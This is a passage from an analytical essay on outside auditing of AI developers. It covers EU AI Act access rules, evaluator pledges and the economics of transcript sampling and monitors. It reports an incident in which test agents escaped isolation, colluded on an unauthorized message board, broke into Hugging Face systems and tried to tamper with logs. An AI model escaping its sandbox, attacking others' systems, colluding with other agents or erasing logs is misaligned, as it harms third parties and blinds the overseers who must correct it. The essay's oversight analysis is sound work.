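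The result assumes that the regulator knows where the conflict lies and receives an accurate summary. A provider's conflict is about money, so an auditor can check the model's identity and the token counts. But if a model may have acquired a goal nobody intended, the auditor doesn't know which disagreement to look for, and the theorem provides no method for choosing the summary. It does imply that a tool which describes the model's average behaviour well may miss the part relevant to the conflict.

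### What outsiders can demand

European Union law now gives regulators some access. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and impose fines. To evaluate a model, it can request access through the provider's interface or other technical means, including source code. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that the Act also gives national authorities access to the source code of "high-risk" systems, but only after testing based on the provider's documents has proved insufficient.

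Elsewhere, access depends largely on the developer's consent. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. In early October these pledges were less than a month old, too recent to judge by results. Audit laws such as Illinois SB 315 are meant to make outside review mandatory. How much such a law achieves will depend on which of the table's columns it gives auditors access to.

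*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes inspection before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. Inspections that developers schedule around a public release can miss harm from a model they use only internally, as happened in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible.

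The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, working with the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

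The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not discover until July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites a talk in which OpenAI said it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation to have some credentials revoked, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

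For most of that time, OpenAI did not need better tools for reading activations, because the agents had written to one another in words that investigators could later read. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the automatic safeguards in the company's public products would have identified the incident as unsafe.

Reading a small sample might also have been enough. If 700 of 1,200 agents took part, a random sample of five would include at least one participant about 99% of the time. Somebody would still have had to read and understand the five transcripts during the attack or soon after, and the records would have had to be intact. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents tried to tamper with logs.

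People also have to act on what they read. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to CyberScoop, the behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier.

The outside investigation shows how narrow access by agreement can be. Three people worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to 13, although the version on Redwood Research's website gives the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13. Neither period includes May. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.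 A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* still objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that American plane crash investigators have.

METR wants future investigations to go further, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants outsiders to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned corrections would work. Investigators can't answer these questions from logs of the incident alone. They would also need training records and, to find out what the agents would have done in other circumstances, the ability to rerun the agents.

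### The cost of reading

Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have about seven seconds for each of 70,000 messages and files. Economists call this problem costly verification. The principal can find out what the agent did but has to pay for every check, and can save money by checking at random.

If a developer reads a random share q of all transcripts, and n of them contain a misdeed that a reader would recognise, the chance of finding at least one is

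1 − (1 − q)^n

| Share of transcripts read | One misdeed | 10 misdeeds | 100 misdeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Reading transcripts at random can reveal a habit, even a fairly rare one, with little effort. It is nearly useless for finding a single serious act, because a 95% chance of finding the one transcript that contains it requires reading 95% of all transcripts. Monitors that take fewer resources than human reading can improve the odds by flagging transcripts for people to read. At the median error rates of the lie-detecting probe described earlier, reading the roughly 2% of transcripts that it flags would find a single lie 40% of the time, compared with 2% for the same amount of random reading.

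Random audits can also deter misconduct if the agent has something to lose. Suppose a customer audits one provider in ten each year with a test that detects substitution 69% of the time. A cheating provider then has a 6.9% chance of being caught, so to deter cheating, the penalty must be more than about 14.5 times what the provider saves by it. A lower penalty is enough if the customer audits more often. But the test sometimes flags honest providers too, and a larger penalty does them more harm. By contrast, when a developer reads its own model's transcripts, it is mainly to find out what needs correcting.

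The law can give principals a reason to read what is recorded. Gabison and Xian explain that in the United States a principal who fails to supervise an agent with reasonable care can be liable for harm the agent does to others, and that the level of supervision required depends on the circumstances. They also note that users may have difficulty discovering defects in an AI agent and be unable to correct the ones they find. A rule that requires customers to supervise will therefore prevent little harm if only the developer can see what went wrong.

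Finding one misdeed is more useful when copies of the same model committed the others, because the copies share a policy. If copies of one model committed all 100 misdeeds, a developer who finds one can search the remaining logs for the same behaviour, rerun the case to find out what triggers it, and retrain the model. The 63% in the first row of the table is then roughly the chance of learning about the whole problem.

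The evidence is less complete if the copies worked in different contexts. About 500 of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident did not join the attack, and one declined to take part after judging another agent's conduct malicious. More than one model was involved, but agents with identical weights can also act differently when they have read different messages. A developer who finds one misdeed still has to work out where else it is likely to occur. If the developer does nothing, the same tendency remains in every copy, including any started later.
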